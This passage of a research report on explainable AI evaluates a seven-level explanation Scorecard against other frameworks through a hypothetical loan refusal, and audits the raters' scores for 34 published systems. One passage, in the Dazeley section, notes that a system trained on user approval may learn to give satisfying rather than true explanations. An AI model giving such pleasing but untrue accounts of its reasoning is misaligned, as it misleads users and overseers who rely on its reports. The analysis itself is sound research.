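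Both 2023 articles reply that the objection treats an explanation as finished once the user has received and understood it. They argue that a counterfactual shows users that they can explore further, and how to do it. It is especially useful near the boundary of a category, where a small change to a case can change how it is classified. The table supports this reply for an applicant with sliders, who needs only the last two trials to tell the three lenders apart.

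The reply is weaker for an applicant who gets a letter with one counterfactual and no way to try another. Level 6 includes both systems that let users try other counterfactuals and systems that don't. The raters even gave it to White and Garcez's own system, though they noted that it generated the counterfactuals itself instead of taking them as queries from users. The reply also shows only that counterfactuals have some value, which is not enough to rank them above a diagnosis.

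The Scorecard may also combine two separate dimensions. Levels 1 to 5 differ in what the explanation contains, while Levels 6 and 7 mostly differ in what the user can do with the system. *Evaluating machine-generated explanations* partly acknowledges this, saying that the top two levels may "stand out" because they explicitly involve active exploration by the user. It does not discuss the objection that one scale is ranking two different things, which is this report's inference from the definitions.

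The article answers the part of the objection it acknowledges by arguing that users are active at every level, because they always have to explain the system to themselves, although some don't care to. This is true of users' thinking, but an applicant can think hard about a printed heat map and still have no way to test an idea, whereas the sliders provide one. Comparing the same contents with and without a tool for changing the input shows the difference.

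| What the system presents | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Heat map | Level 1 | Level 6 |
| Decision rule | Level 4 | Level 6 |
| Diagnosis of a failure | Level 5 | Level 6 |

The score in the last column doesn't reflect any differences in content. The definition of Level 7 also ignores these differences, since the explanations that improve there can be at any lower level.

However, the boundary between Levels 5 and 6 does not cleanly separate content from what the user can do, because Level 6 includes both. An applicant can use a slider but can only read a counterfactual sentence from the lender, as with a rule or a diagnosis. Separate scores for content, including counterfactual sentences, and for what the user can do would keep the two dimensions apart. But a system with a good diagnosis and no sliders would then have no fixed rank relative to one with sliders and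 no diagnosis.

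## Scales built on other principles

Researchers working on expert systems separated an explanation's content from the way a user interacts with it long before the Scorecard. Expert systems are programs that draw conclusions from rules written by people, and they were at their height from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s. From 1985 to 1989, DARPA sponsored a project on explanation in these systems. The project's final report, *Explanation and the Theory of Expert Problem Solving* (Chandrasekaran, 1990), divides the task into producing the content of an explanation, fitting it to what the user knows and wants, and displaying it. Much of the Scorecard's Level 7 belongs to the second part, fitting the content to the user.

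### Traces, justifications and strategies

MYCIN, an early expert system, advised doctors on treating infections and could answer questions about its conclusions. In *Approaching Principles of XAI*, Ronge, Bauer and Rathgeber describe these answers as little more than program rules translated into readable text. Moore and Swartout called the idea behind them the "recap as explanation myth". Such a system could repeat the rules it had applied but could not give reasons to believe them.

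Chandrasekaran treats the recap as one of three types of explanation, a scheme that goes back to a 1989 article with Tanner and Josephson. The recap, or trace-based explanation, connects the data in one case to the rules that the program applied. For example, an imaginary medical system explains its diagnosis of cholestasis, a blockage in the flow of bile, by citing the patient's jaundice, high bilirubin and X-rays. A knowledge justification gives reasons for the rules themselves, such as why high bilirubin indicates cholestasis. A strategic explanation describes how the program approaches a problem. For example, the medical system never considered portal hypertension, a circulatory disease, because it had already ruled out circulatory diseases and does not check specific diseases in a category it has ruled out.

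For the refused loan applicant, the trace is "Refused, because 68 is above 63", which is Level 4 on the Scorecard. A strategic explanation would matter if the lender's program checked the burden first and stopped at the first failed condition. The letter would not mention trades or the risk estimate, and the applicant might assume both were fine. In this case they are, but someone with 10 trades and the same burden would get an identical letter.

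Justifications vary more. Chandrasekaran lists four ways a system can get its knowledge, each with its own kind of justification. The table gives an invented example of each kind for the lender's cutoff.

| Where the rule came from | Justification for a cutoff of 63 |
|---|---|
| An authority | "Our lending manual sets the limit at 63." |
| Past cases | "Half of our borrowers above 63 fell behind on their payments." |
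| An inference about what would explain the data | "A burden this high often means that someone is borrowing to pay everyday bills." |
| A deeper understanding of the subject | "People close to their card limits have little credit left when their income drops, so they miss payments." |

These reasons don't fit any obvious level of the Scorecard, because they are facts about lending and borrowers. A letter that states the decision rule is at Level 4 whether or not it includes them.

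However, justification did the most to change users' attitudes in an experiment by Ye and Johnson (1995), reported in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*. In a laboratory, twenty practising auditors evaluated the conclusions of a simulated expert system for auditing that offered all three types of explanation. The explanations could make the system's advice more acceptable to them.

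Twenty people is a small sample, and accepting advice is different from understanding it. Ye and Johnson expected their findings to carry over to other fields where decisions depend on judgement, have serious consequences and are hard to verify. In those fields a convincing reason can also do harm, because users have few other ways to notice bad advice. *The differential use and effect of knowledge-based system explanations* describes earlier research as weakened by its reliance on simulated systems. It also notes that users' expertise affects which types of explanation they choose, so the auditors' preference may not hold for loan applicants.

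*Explanations from intelligent systems*, a 1999 review by Gregor and Benbasat, gives a theoretical reason to expect the auditors' response. It uses Stephen Toulmin's model of argument, in which a claim is supported by data, a warrant that connects the data to the claim, and backing for the warrant. A trace gives the applicant the data (a burden of 68) and the warrant (the cutoff), but the backing has to come from a justification. Gregor and Benbasat predict that explanations with adequate justification will be more persuasive and lead to greater trust. They also conclude that people will not use explanations that take too much effort to get, which is a problem for Level 6 if an applicant has to work out the lender's rule by moving three sliders.

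### Three dimensions instead of a ladder

A persuasive reason for a lender's cutoff may not be the reason the lender adopted it. Chandrasekaran distinguishes explanations that a system produces by introspection, using a record of its own steps, from those it concocts to make a decision plausible, regardless of how it reached that decision. He compares the concocted kind to a mathematical proof, which can persuade readers without showing how the mathematician discovered the theorem.

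*Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, which Sheh and Monteath first published in 2018, also has where an explanation comes from as its first dimension, called source. The other two dimensions are depth and scope.

Depth concerns how far back the explanation goes. An "attribute" explanation describes how the model used the features, while a "model" explanation also covers how training data and background knowledge produced the model. Sheh and Monteath divide attribute explanations into those that only identify the features ("attribute identity") and those that also show how the features affected the decision, for example by giving a cutoff ("attribute use").

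An explanation's scope is "justification" if the explanation concerns particular decisions and "teaching" if it goes beyond them. This sense of "justification" is unrelated to the type of explanation with that name in expert systems.

| What the applicant reads | Depth | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| "Your revolving burden counted against you." | Attribute identity | Justification |
| "Refused, because 68 is above 63." | Attribute use | Justification |
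| "With a burden of 63, we would have approved you." | Attribute use | Teaching |
| The full three-part rule | Attribute use | Teaching |
| "We chose 63 because it best separated good payers from bad ones in our past loans." | Model | Teaching |

The counterfactual in the third row is labelled "teaching" rather than "justification", even though it concerns a single refusal, because Sheh and Monteath's examples of teaching include the question of how far an attribute would have to move to change a decision. The table has no column for source because the applicant can't tell the source from the wording.

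Sheh and Monteath think the field has largely forgotten model explanations. If a military system mistakes a turtle for a weapon, its operators will want to know how it learned to, because that may show where else it will make the same mistake. Model explanations resemble the Scorecard's Level 5 but don't match it exactly. The note about the forest-fire detector, which traces false alarms to smoke in the training images, is a model explanation. The letter about the boiler is also at Level 5, but it leaves out how anyone arrived at the rule, so its depth is only attribute use.

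A readable model does not always explain much. Lender Z, from the earlier comparison of three lenders, accepts any burden up to the number of trades plus 38. A decision tree splits cases on one feature at a time, so it can reproduce this policy only with a separate cutoff for each number of trades, such as 63 for 25 trades and 64 for 26. Someone could read every branch without noticing the simple rule behind them. Sheh and Monteath discuss a tree with the same kind of diagonal boundary. They conclude that it supports neither introspective nor teaching explanations of the features involved, although decision trees in general can support every combination of their categories.

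The three dimensions are meant to match explanations to applications and don't add up to an overall rank. According to Sheh and Monteath, a service robot may do better to give its user an explanation that is easy to accept than one that is true, provided the explanation fits what the robot does. Investigators studying a self-driving car need the true reason for its behavior, but they are willing to work hard to understand it.

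### Ranking by what the system takes into account

*Levels of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Human-Aligned Conversational Explanations* (Dazeley, Vamplew and colleagues, 2021) again uses ordered levels, with the order adapted from research on animal behaviour. Researchers in that field ask how much intention an observer has to assume to explain what an animal does. A vervet monkey that gives an alarm call when it sees a snake may simply be reacting. If it heads for a patch of bright colour in the trees, the explanation probably includes a desire for fruit. A monkey in a zoo that sees the keeper carrying a bucket may have some idea of what the keeper intends.

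Dazeley and colleagues apply the same progression to AI systems. Their main example is a self-driving car that has hit a pedestrian.

| Level | What the explanation refers to | What the car might report |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive (zero-order) | The immediate input | It did not recognise a person pushing a bicycle |
| Disposition (first-order) | The system's goals, beliefs or memories | Its goal was to stay in the right lane, because its exit was close |
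| Social (second-order) | Its model of what others think or intend | It predicted that the person was giving way |
| Cultural (Nth-order) | Its model of what others expect of it | It had the right of way, and the person would expect it to continue |
| Reflective (meta) | How it produced or selected an explanation | How it concluded that the person was giving way |

The reflective level runs alongside the other four, since a user can ask how the system arrived at an explanation at any of them.

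The example comes from a fatal collision involving an Uber test car, though Dazeley and colleagues do not claim to explain that crash. They cite preliminary findings that the car detected the pedestrian six seconds before impact. It determined that it needed to brake hard 1.3 seconds before impact, but its emergency braking was not enabled. This reason for not braking has no clear place on the ladder. Dazeley and colleagues mention incorrect settings and mechanical failures separately, as more traditional faults.

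The lender's rule has no goals and no model of what applicants think. Dazeley and colleagues consider it fairly meaningless to ask for a disposition explanation of ordinary predictive models like this one. The heat map, the rule and the sliders are therefore all reactive, which is the lowest level. Dazeley and colleagues explicitly include at this level the question of whether changing a factor would have changed the decision.

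Counterfactuals also occur at higher levels of this scale. For example, someone playing cards against a program might ask how it would have responded to a larger raise, and the answer could be that it would have suspected a bluff, which is a social explanation. Explanations at several levels of this scale can be counterfactual, whereas counterfactuals have their own high level on the Scorecard.

The lender could still add a reflective explanation, such as "We mention only your burden because our letters list only the conditions that an applicant failed". This would tell the applicant how to interpret the letter's omission of trades and the risk estimate.

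Explanations at a low level on this scale can still be valuable. Dazeley and colleagues describe reactive explanations as "possibly one of the most valuable", partly because they let engineers check that a system is using the right inputs.

The reflective level is meant to address a problem of trust. A system that learns to explain itself by pleasing users may learn to give satisfying explanations instead of true ones. Dazeley and colleagues argue that a reflective explanation avoids this because it only interprets the process behind an explanation and has no connection to the system's rewards. However, this independence is only part of their definition, so the problem would return if a developer also trained reflective explanations on user approval. The paper offers a conceptual model and leaves building such a system to future work.

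### Ranking by what the user knows

Sanneman and Shah's framework ranks explanations by what the user learns from them. It adapts Endsley's account of situation awareness, which is roughly a person's knowledge of what is going on around them. Endsley separates perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024) describes the equivalents for a user of an AI system as knowing what the system decided, why, and what it will decide in a similar situation.

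"We refused your application" is enough to reach the first of these levels, although it is at the null level on the Scorecard. "Because 68 is above 63" reaches the second. The full rule makes the third possible because the applicant can use it to predict, for example, that a new application with a burden of 60 and 22 trades would fail.

Other papers define the levels a little differently. In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (2022), the first level covers the current state of the world, and the second introduces the system's decision-making. *Towards an Explanation Space to Align Humans and Explainable-AI Teamwork* (2021), which follows a related model, labels the top layer "What if?" and places contrasts and counterfactuals there.

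These levels describe what a person knows, so researchers can test for them by asking users questions. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* describes a user study with a set of questions for each level. If an applicant misreads the lender's full rule and can't predict the next decision, the explanation has not produced the third level of awareness in that applicant, although its Scorecard level would stay the same.

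Users do not have to reach the levels in order. *Systematic Literature Review on Cyber Situational Awareness Visualizations* (2021) describes them as ascending levels of awareness rather than linear stages. A loan broker who has seen hundreds of refusals might predict the next one without being able to state the rule. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) notes that operators can make bad decisions even with excellent situation awareness. For example, an applicant who knows exactly why the lender refused the loan may still not pay off the $500 that would change the decision.

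### Comparing the scales

The table below compares the four schemes with the Scorecard, using the lender's explanations. The entries are inferences from the definitions, and some are debatable. The column for Sheh and Monteath leaves out source, which depends on how the lender produced each explanation.

| What the applicant gets | Scorecard | Expert-system type | Sheh and Monteath | Dazeley and colleagues | Situation awareness |
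|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bare refusal | Null | None | None | None | What |
| "Your burden counted" | 1 | Part of a trace | Attribute identity, justification | Reactive | Part of why |
| Borrowers A and B, whom the rule judged correctly | 2 | None | Teaching, depth unclear | Reactive | Some help with what next |
| Borrower C, whom it misjudged | 3 | None | Teaching, depth unclear | Reactive | Some help with what next |
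| "68 is above 63" | 4 | Trace | Attribute use, justification | Reactive | Why |
| The full three-part rule | 4 | The rule behind the trace | Attribute use, teaching | Reactive | Why and what next |
| The letter about the boiler | 5 | None, since it faults the rule | Attribute use, justification | Reactive | Why and what next |
| "With a burden of 63, we would have approved you" | 6 | None | Attribute use, teaching | Reactive | What next, for one case |
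| A page that adapts to the applicant | 7 | Depends on the content | Depends on the content | Depends on the content | Depends on the content |
| A reason for the cutoff | No clear level | Knowledge justification | Model, teaching | No clear level | Part of why |

The sentence about a burden of 63 is at Level 6 on the Scorecard, at the bottom of Dazeley and colleagues' ladder, and at the top of the version of situation awareness whose top layer is "What if?"

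The two scales can even rank a pair of systems in opposite orders. Suppose a rival lender uses an AI agent that models its customers' intentions. The agent refuses the same applicant and writes, "You borrowed a lot in one month, and I took this as a sign that you expected to lose your job". This gives the system's reasoning, so it is at Level 4 on the Scorecard, below the sentence about a burden of 63. On Dazeley and colleagues' ladder it is a social explanation, two levels above that sentence. Neither ranking is wrong, because the sentence about the burden gives the applicant a target, while the agent's letter gives them an assumption to dispute, perhaps by sending in the receipt for the boiler.

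Researchers in the wider field have similar disagreements. Speith's *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods* (2022) examines eleven recent papers that classify such methods. Some classify by how a method works and others by the kind of result it produces. Even when two schemes have roughly comparable categories, they can place the same method in different ones. Speith recommends different approaches for different readers, such as people developing new methods and people choosing one for an application.

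Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, argues that there are several types of explanation, each with its own standard of success. An explanation that satisfies an engineer who wants to expose a model's inner mechanism may not satisfy an applicant who wants to understand a refusal, and vice versa.

Anyone who claims that one system "explains better" than another therefore needs to name the scale and the use. The claim is safer when one system provides everything the other does and more. If the rival lender added the sentence about a burden of 63 to its agent's letter, the combined letter would rank at least as high as either part on the Scorecard and on Dazeley and colleagues' ladder. It could still do worse on a test of situation awareness if the added sentence left applicants less able to say why the lender had refused them.

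## What scoring published systems showed

*Evaluating machine-generated explanations* reports a trial in which three of its five authors used the Scorecard to rate 34 systems from the published literature. It gives a short description and a score for each system, so readers can recount the scores and compare the raters' decisions with one another and with the original papers.

### Choosing and scoring the systems

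The team searched for articles that mentioned explainable AI or a similar phrase and found 165. They read the abstracts, skimmed the texts, and dropped the many articles that mentioned explanation in their titles or keywords but dealt with formal properties of models. They also removed reviews and opinion pieces, partly because the writers had often made up the sample explanations themselves. This left 33 articles, one of which described two systems. The sample therefore consists of research systems whose developers published an example of a machine-generated explanation, and these systems may not resemble the AI products people use every day.

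The raters were two cognitive psychologists and a doctoral student in intelligent systems and robotics. They borrowed their procedure from protocol analysis, in which independent judges sort statements into predefined categories and then discuss their disagreements.

| Stage | What the raters did | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| First scoring | Two raters worked independently, using the earlier Scorecard by Klein and colleagues | About 50% |
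| First discussion | Both raters changed some of their scores | 70% |
| Third rater | A third researcher scored the systems; the team then refined Levels 4 to 7, and each rater changed one to three scores | 70% to 87%, depending on the pair |
| Final discussion | The raters settled the remaining cases | 100% |

Many early disagreements were about what counts as a success or a failure. One system recommended films and showed how many viewers had rated each film highly. The raters scored it at Level 1 because the ratings were a fact about viewers. They also had trouble with heat maps because a comparison of several maps could qualify for Level 6.

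Only the 50% figure clearly measures agreement between raters who had not yet discussed the systems. The later figures show that the raters could persuade each other, which is easier than agreeing independently. According to the article, earlier research with this method needed one or two rounds of scoring, while this study took three. The raters worked remotely over several sessions, and the article recommends that future teams discuss their scores in person.

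### Agreement corrected for chance

Two raters would sometimes agree even if they ignored the systems and picked levels at random. A common way to correct for this is a statistic called kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when raters agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 when they always agree. *Evaluating machine-generated explanations* reports neither kappa nor each rater's own scores, so the calculation here is only an illustration. It assumes that each rater used each level as often as it appears in the final scores.

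Twelve of the 34 systems, or 35%, scored Level 6. Two raters who each picked Level 6 at random 35% of the time would both pick it for about 12.5% of the systems. The same calculation gives 7% for Level 1, 3% for Level 4, and about 1.5% for all the other levels together. Adding these percentages gives a chance agreement of about 24%.

| Observed agreement | Kappa, if chance agreement is 24% |
|---|---|
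| 50% | 0.34 |
| 70% | 0.61 |
| 87% | 0.83 |

So 70% agreement is about 60% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The value for 50% is the least certain, because the raters were then using the earlier Scorecard and their scores may have been distributed differently.

This version of kappa weights all disagreements equally, so a dispute between Levels 6 and 7 counts as much as one between Levels 1 and 7. Other versions give partial credit for near misses, but someone has to decide how much, because an ordinal scale doesn't define the distances between levels.

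The raters revised the definitions while scoring these same systems, which is a bigger problem than chance. For example, they made the definition of Level 6 more specific about counterfactuals and semi-factuals after seeing which systems were hard to score. The final definitions therefore fit these 34 systems partly because the raters adjusted them to fit. A better test would have new raters use the printed definitions to score systems that played no part in the revision, and would measure agreement before the raters discussed their scores.

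### Counting the scores

Adding up the individual entries gives these totals.

| Level | Systems | An example from the study |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Surface features | 9 | A text classifier highlights "sickness" and "discomfort" in a passage about medicine |
| 2. Instances of success | 3 | A traffic monitor marks the cars that led it to call a road congested |
| 3. Instances of failure | 2 | A photo classifier shows heat maps for two rival categories |
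| 4. AI reasoning | 6 | A study of obesity presents rules that link genes |
| 5. Diagnosis of failures | 0 | None |
| 6. Exploration | 12 | An object recogniser shows which features would have to change for it to call a toad a frog |
| 7. Interactive adaptation | 2 | A tool for handwriting recognition lets experts refine the network |

According to the article's summary, 11 reports reached Levels 6 and 7, five of them from 2020 or later. But the article's entries place 14 systems from 13 reports at those levels. The summary's figures match Level 6 alone, which has 12 systems from 11 reports, five of them with printed dates of 2020 or later. The summary probably left out Level 7 by mistake.

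According to the entries, the two largest areas of application, classification and decision making, each have four systems at Level 1 and five at Level 6, so together they have eight at Level 1 and ten at Level 6. Another sentence in the results gives only the figures four and five for the two areas, which are easy to misread as combined totals. The article's totals by area also add up to 33 instead of 34, because it lists 15 classification systems and the entries contain 16.

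These errors are small, and the scores cluster at both ends of the scale with or without them. But some of the scores are doubtful.

### One system with two scores

One of the two Level 7 scores belongs to an entry listed under Vilone and Longo. The entry describes a system that retrieves pictures, shows a heat map for each, and lets the user mark which pictures are right. It quotes two phrases about this system, both from the abstract of *Explainable, Interactive Content-Based Image Retrieval*, by Vasu, Hu and colleagues. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Vilone and Longo, 2020) is instead a review of about 350 articles on the subject, and the raters had said that they excluded reviews.

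The article by Vasu and colleagues has its own entry immediately above, where the same system gets Level 6. Both entries list the same example objects (cats, tables and carrots). The raters therefore gave one system two different scores without noticing, even after reaching 100% agreement.

The right score depends on what the user's feedback changes. If a user submits a picture of a spoon, for example, the system returns similar pictures with heat maps showing which regions match the spoon. The user marks results as relevant or irrelevant, and these marks train a small classifier that reorders the results. The system makes the heat maps by covering each part of a picture in turn, and Vasu and colleagues' formula for them does not include the user's marks. The feedback therefore improves the search results but not the way the system explains them. If Level 7 requires the explanations to improve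 too, the system does not reach it.

Level 6 is also doubtful. The system covers parts of the pictures internally, but neither entry mentions a counterfactual or a tool that lets the user edit a picture. Retrieved pictures with heat maps fit Level 2, or Level 3 when some results are wrong.

The other Level 7 score, for the handwriting tool by Choo and Liu (2018), has a similar problem. The tool received it because experts can use their knowledge to refine the network, but the entry contains no mention of improvements to the explanations. According to the entry, users can change the network's configuration and watch the output change, which supports a Level 6 score. On a strict reading, no system in the sample reached Level 7.

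Two DARPA projects ended with systems that let users manipulate explanations, which *Evaluating machine-generated explanations* gives as another reason to think Level 7 is achievable. But this ability is what distinguishes Level 6, and the article doesn't say whether the systems also learned from their users.

### A game-playing agent at Level 3

The article calls one unnamed system perhaps the best example of the subtleties of scoring. The description matches the work in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) on an AI agent that plays a simple strategy game. At each step the agent must attack something in one of four areas of the map. It gains points for damaging enemies and loses points when it or its allies are damaged.

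The agent's choices came with two kinds of explanation. Heat maps showed which properties of the objects on the map, such as health or size, most influenced each choice. Bars showed how many future points the agent expected from each possible attack, in six categories such as "enemy fort destroyed".

The bars looked like AI reasoning, which would be Level 4, but the raters decided they were only more cues, like the heat maps. They then raised the score from Level 1 to Level 3 because, they wrote, the agent "was programmed to sometimes fail" and users could see these failures.

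Anderson and colleagues don't mention any such programming. They trained the agent for 30,000 games, until it chose its actions well. It died four times during the 14 decisions that participants watched, but these deaths were not clearly failures. The participant who described the agent best thought it was sometimes right to let itself be destroyed, because with low health it could survive only by attacking allies, which would lose it many points.

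The deaths were also not part of the explanation. The study's 124 participants were in four groups, which saw the heat maps, the bars, both, or neither. Every group saw the agent's moves and their consequences. If watching the agent die is enough for Level 3, the group that received no explanation also reached Level 3.

Level 4 is at least as defensible. The agent always chose the attack with the highest expected total, and the bars showed what went into each total. This is close to a list of the goals most active when the system chose, and such a list qualifies under the definition of Level 4.

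The bars also helped some participants find a flaw. The agent predicted it would lose points for damaging allies even when it attacked an enemy, because it had learned from games in which it sometimes attacked at random. The eight people who noticed this excessive caution had all seen the bars. But the system didn't identify the flaw or its cause, so this doesn't justify Level 5.

The raters made another mistake in their entry that could have affected the score. They wrote that the system removed elements from the game and that participants had to anticipate what the agent would do. In the original study, the program altered the board only to calculate the heat maps. Level 6 would have been a reasonable score if participants had seen the agent respond to altered boards.

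### A self-driving system at Level 4

The raters kept Kim and colleagues' (2021) self-driving system, mentioned earlier, at Level 4 because users could not correct its explanations. Elsewhere, *Evaluating machine-generated explanations* cites the same system as an example of the user participation that defines Level 7.

An earlier paper on the system supports the lower score, though for a different reason. *Advisable Learning for Self-driving Vehicles by Internalizing Observation-to-Action Rules* (Kim, Moon and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that puts what it sees into words, such as "the road is wet", turns this into a command, such as "slow down", and passes the command to the part that controls the car. People advise the model by supplying rules that pair observations with actions. The raters scored a later article, *Towards Explainable and Advisable Model for Self-driving Cars*,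 whose abstract begins with the same sentences.

In the 2020 version, people give this advice during training. Kim and colleagues contrast this with systems that expect a passenger to give advice on the road. A passenger in their car could read the explanations but couldn't correct them or the driving, so the system has none of the exchange with its user that Level 7 requires.

The score of 4 is harder to reconcile with some of the Level 1 scores. The self-driving system explains, for example, that the car slows because it is approaching an intersection and the light is red. The raters treated such sentences as decision rules. But they gave Level 1 to a system that labels organs in medical images and explains, for example, that an organ is the bladder because it is stretched and lies below the right kidney. They also gave Level 1 to an earlier system by the same team, which classifies pictures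 of shapes and gives its reasons in the same form.

All three systems name features and join them to a conclusion with "because". The hypothetical lender's "Refused, because 68 is above 63" has the same form, so these precedents could justify scoring it at either Level 1 or Level 4. If the raters had treated all the "because" sentences as rules, they would have placed seven systems at Level 1 and eight at Level 4, instead of nine and six.

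### A diagnosis hidden by a score of 6

No system received a score of 5, but this doesn't mean that none could diagnose its failures. Wang and colleagues (2022) built a tool for investigating why the AI in self-driving cars fails to detect objects. Its entry mentions features, successful and failed detections, and reasons for accidents. Users can also change details of a scene to see what the system would do.

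The raters recognised the reasons for accidents as Level 5, but a system's score is the highest level that any part reaches, and this system's tool for changing scenes reaches Level 6. Without that tool, the system would have scored 5. The table's zero for Level 5 therefore means that no system had 5 as its highest level. *Evaluating machine-generated explanations* acknowledges this and suggests that more recent systems might score at Level 5.

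The rule also gives scorers much less reason to check the lower levels. In the same entry, the tool is credited with Level 4 for a colour scale in which darker boxes mean lower activation in the network. The colour scale seems to be a surface feature rather than a decision rule, but correcting the Level 4 credit would not change the tool's score.

### What reached Level 6

Level 6 was the most common score, so the overall result depends heavily on what the raters accepted as Level 6. Based on their entries, the 12 systems fall into three groups.

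| What the entry describes | Systems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactuals that the system produces | 5 | A refused borrower learns that an income of $45,000 would have been enough |
| A tool for changing an input or seeing what a change would do | 3 | A clinician explores how a patient's measurements affect the predicted risk |
| Neither | 4 | A slider makes a written explanation shorter or longer |

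The slider is part of a tool that compares two predictions. At its briefest setting, the text states only that the predictions may differ because of some features. A longer version gives the number of features and their share of the total. Moving the slider changes the text, but not the input or the prediction.

One article describes two other systems without clear counterfactuals. The first advises people who monitor ships, states how confident it is, and offers more information on request. In the second, a cartoon robot asks young people with diabetes to choose between courses of action. The raters gave this system Level 6 because the choices encourage patients to make comparisons, although a patient who compares two treatments may learn nothing about how the AI works. The fourth system without clear counterfactuals is the image-retrieval system by Vasu and colleagues.

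The raters were stricter with an intensive care system that lists conditions under which it would have predicted that a patient was in shock. They gave it Level 4, even though they call the list a counterfactual rule and a counterfactual was enough for Level 6 elsewhere. One could defend the lower score by reading the list as a plain decision rule.

The definition of Level 6 can be applied more strictly and evenly by removing the duplicate entry, excluding the four systems without a counterfactual or a suitable tool from that level, adding the intensive-care system, and moving the handwriting tool down from Level 7. This puts 10 of 33 systems (30%) at Level 6 and none at Level 7, compared with 14 of 34 (41%) at those two levels in the printed scores. Both counts use the same definitions, and both rely on judgement.

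### Whether explanations were improving

*Evaluating machine-generated explanations* concludes that "progress is being made", partly because a smaller share of systems produced only Level 1 explanations than in an earlier analysis from the DARPA programme. The share fell from 45% (five of the eleven teams' systems) to 26% (nine of 34) in the later study.

This is weak evidence of progress. The two analyses looked at different systems, and the earlier one took place early in the programme, when the teams were still developing theirs. It also covered only eleven systems, so each one has a large effect on the share. If three had stopped at Level 1 instead of five, the share would have been 27%, almost the same as in the later study.

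The 34 systems also allow a comparison over time, though the team didn't plan one. The article says that the search covered 2019 to 2021, but 12 of the systems come from reports published before 2019. (Two more have printed dates of 2009 and 2012, but details in the reference list place both in 2021.)

| Systems at Level 6 or 7 | Before 2019 | 2019 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Printed scores | 4 of 12 (33%) | 10 of 22 (45%) |
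| Stricter count | 2 of 12 (17%) | 8 of 21 (38%) |

Both rows suggest progress, but they include too few systems to establish it. Even in the stricter count, chance could easily explain the difference. If the ten high-scoring systems were spread at random among the 33, two or fewer would be in the older group about 19% of the time. The older reports also fell outside the period the search was meant to cover, so they may not represent the systems of their time.

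### Use by other teams

A brief search found no later study in which another team scored systems with the Scorecard. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) presents a separate instrument, which researchers at Victoria University of Wellington and RMIT University in Melbourne developed in response to transparency standards they consider too high-level. The names are easy to confuse, especially since the 2023 article sometimes calls its own scale "the Scoresheet".

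The published evidence on whether people can apply the Scorecard consistently comes from three raters, all members of the team that developed it. The team invited other researchers to apply and refine the levels, and asked developers to report whether the scale was useful.

The user experiments the team called for would help fill a large gap. Only 11 of the 165 articles in the original search described the methods and results of experiments with human participants.

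## Experiments on whether higher levels help users

*Evaluating machine-generated explanations* proposes using the levels as an independent variable. Researchers could give groups of people explanations at different levels and test whether those given higher-level explanations are more satisfied, trust the AI more, or form richer mental models. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment.

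An experiment comparing all seven levels would be hard to run well. Suppose researchers sent seven groups of loan applicants seven letters from the hypothetical lender, one for each level. If the letter about the boiler did better than the heat map, the reason could be its level, its length or the time people spent on it. The researchers would also have to pick one explanation to represent each level, and that choice could decide the result. For example, a single counterfactual sentence and a page with three sliders are both at Level 6.

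Some recent studies separate such factors. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026) describes a study with 32 participants that varied the amount of detail independently of whether people received it all at once or in steps. *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025) combined three types of image explanation with four ways of presenting each, one of which let people edit the image and watch the prediction and the explanation change. This design comes close to comparing the same contents with and without a tool for exploration. But the study was exploratory and used mock-ups with 24 people, so it cannot show whether an explanation with the tool belongs at a higher level.

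The evidence so far comes from experiments that compare particular kinds of explanation. Most were not designed with the Scorecard in mind, so the levels given here are inferred from its definitions.

### Four outcomes that can come apart

An explanation can help in four ways, and researchers measure each of them differently.

To measure satisfaction, *Measures for explainable AI* offers a questionnaire in which users rate seven statements from 1 to 5, such as that the explanation seems complete. Other researchers ask users for a ranking. In *From Facts to Foils* (2025), 17 participants looked at six scenes in which a smart home did something confusing. For each scene, they ranked a causal explanation, a counterfactual and no explanation. The resulting 102 rankings measure only which options participants preferred.

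To measure understanding, researchers usually hide the system's output and ask people to predict it. *Measures for explainable AI* recommends also asking for a confidence rating and a reason, which helps distinguish understanding from a lucky guess. It also describes planting errors in an explanation to see whether people find them.

Task performance is the quality of the decisions people make with the system's help. Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong.

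Performance can improve even if people get no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a system is right about 80 loans out of 100. A loan officer accepts its answer 70% of the time, at random, and does the opposite in the other cases. The officer makes 62 correct decisions, 56 by accepting right answers and 6 by rejecting wrong ones. If a persuasive explanation raises acceptance to 90%, still at random, the officer makes 74 correct decisions. But the officer now accepts 18 of the system's 20 mistakes instead of 14, and would have made 80 correct decisions by accepting every answer.

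*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a study by Bansal and colleagues (2021) with more than 1,500 participants. People who got an explanation with every recommendation were more likely to accept the AI's decisions, including the wrong ones.

In *Proxy tasks and subjective measures can be misleading in evaluating explainable AI systems*, Buçinca and colleagues (2020) tested whether prediction tasks and subjective ratings indicate how well people make AI-assisted decisions. People predicted the AI's decisions in some experiments and made the decisions themselves with its help in others. The results for prediction did not carry over to actual decisions, and ratings of trust and preference did not predict how well people decided. So users may like Level 6, or predict a system better at Level 4, without making better decisions.

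### Visible weights in a pricing model

The most thorough evidence on decision rules comes from *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018). The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the sale prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with the help of a linear regression, a model that multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results.

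All participants saw the same apartments, the same eight facts about each one and, with one exception, the same model predictions. The groups differed in whether the model used two of the facts or all eight, and in whether participants could see its weights.

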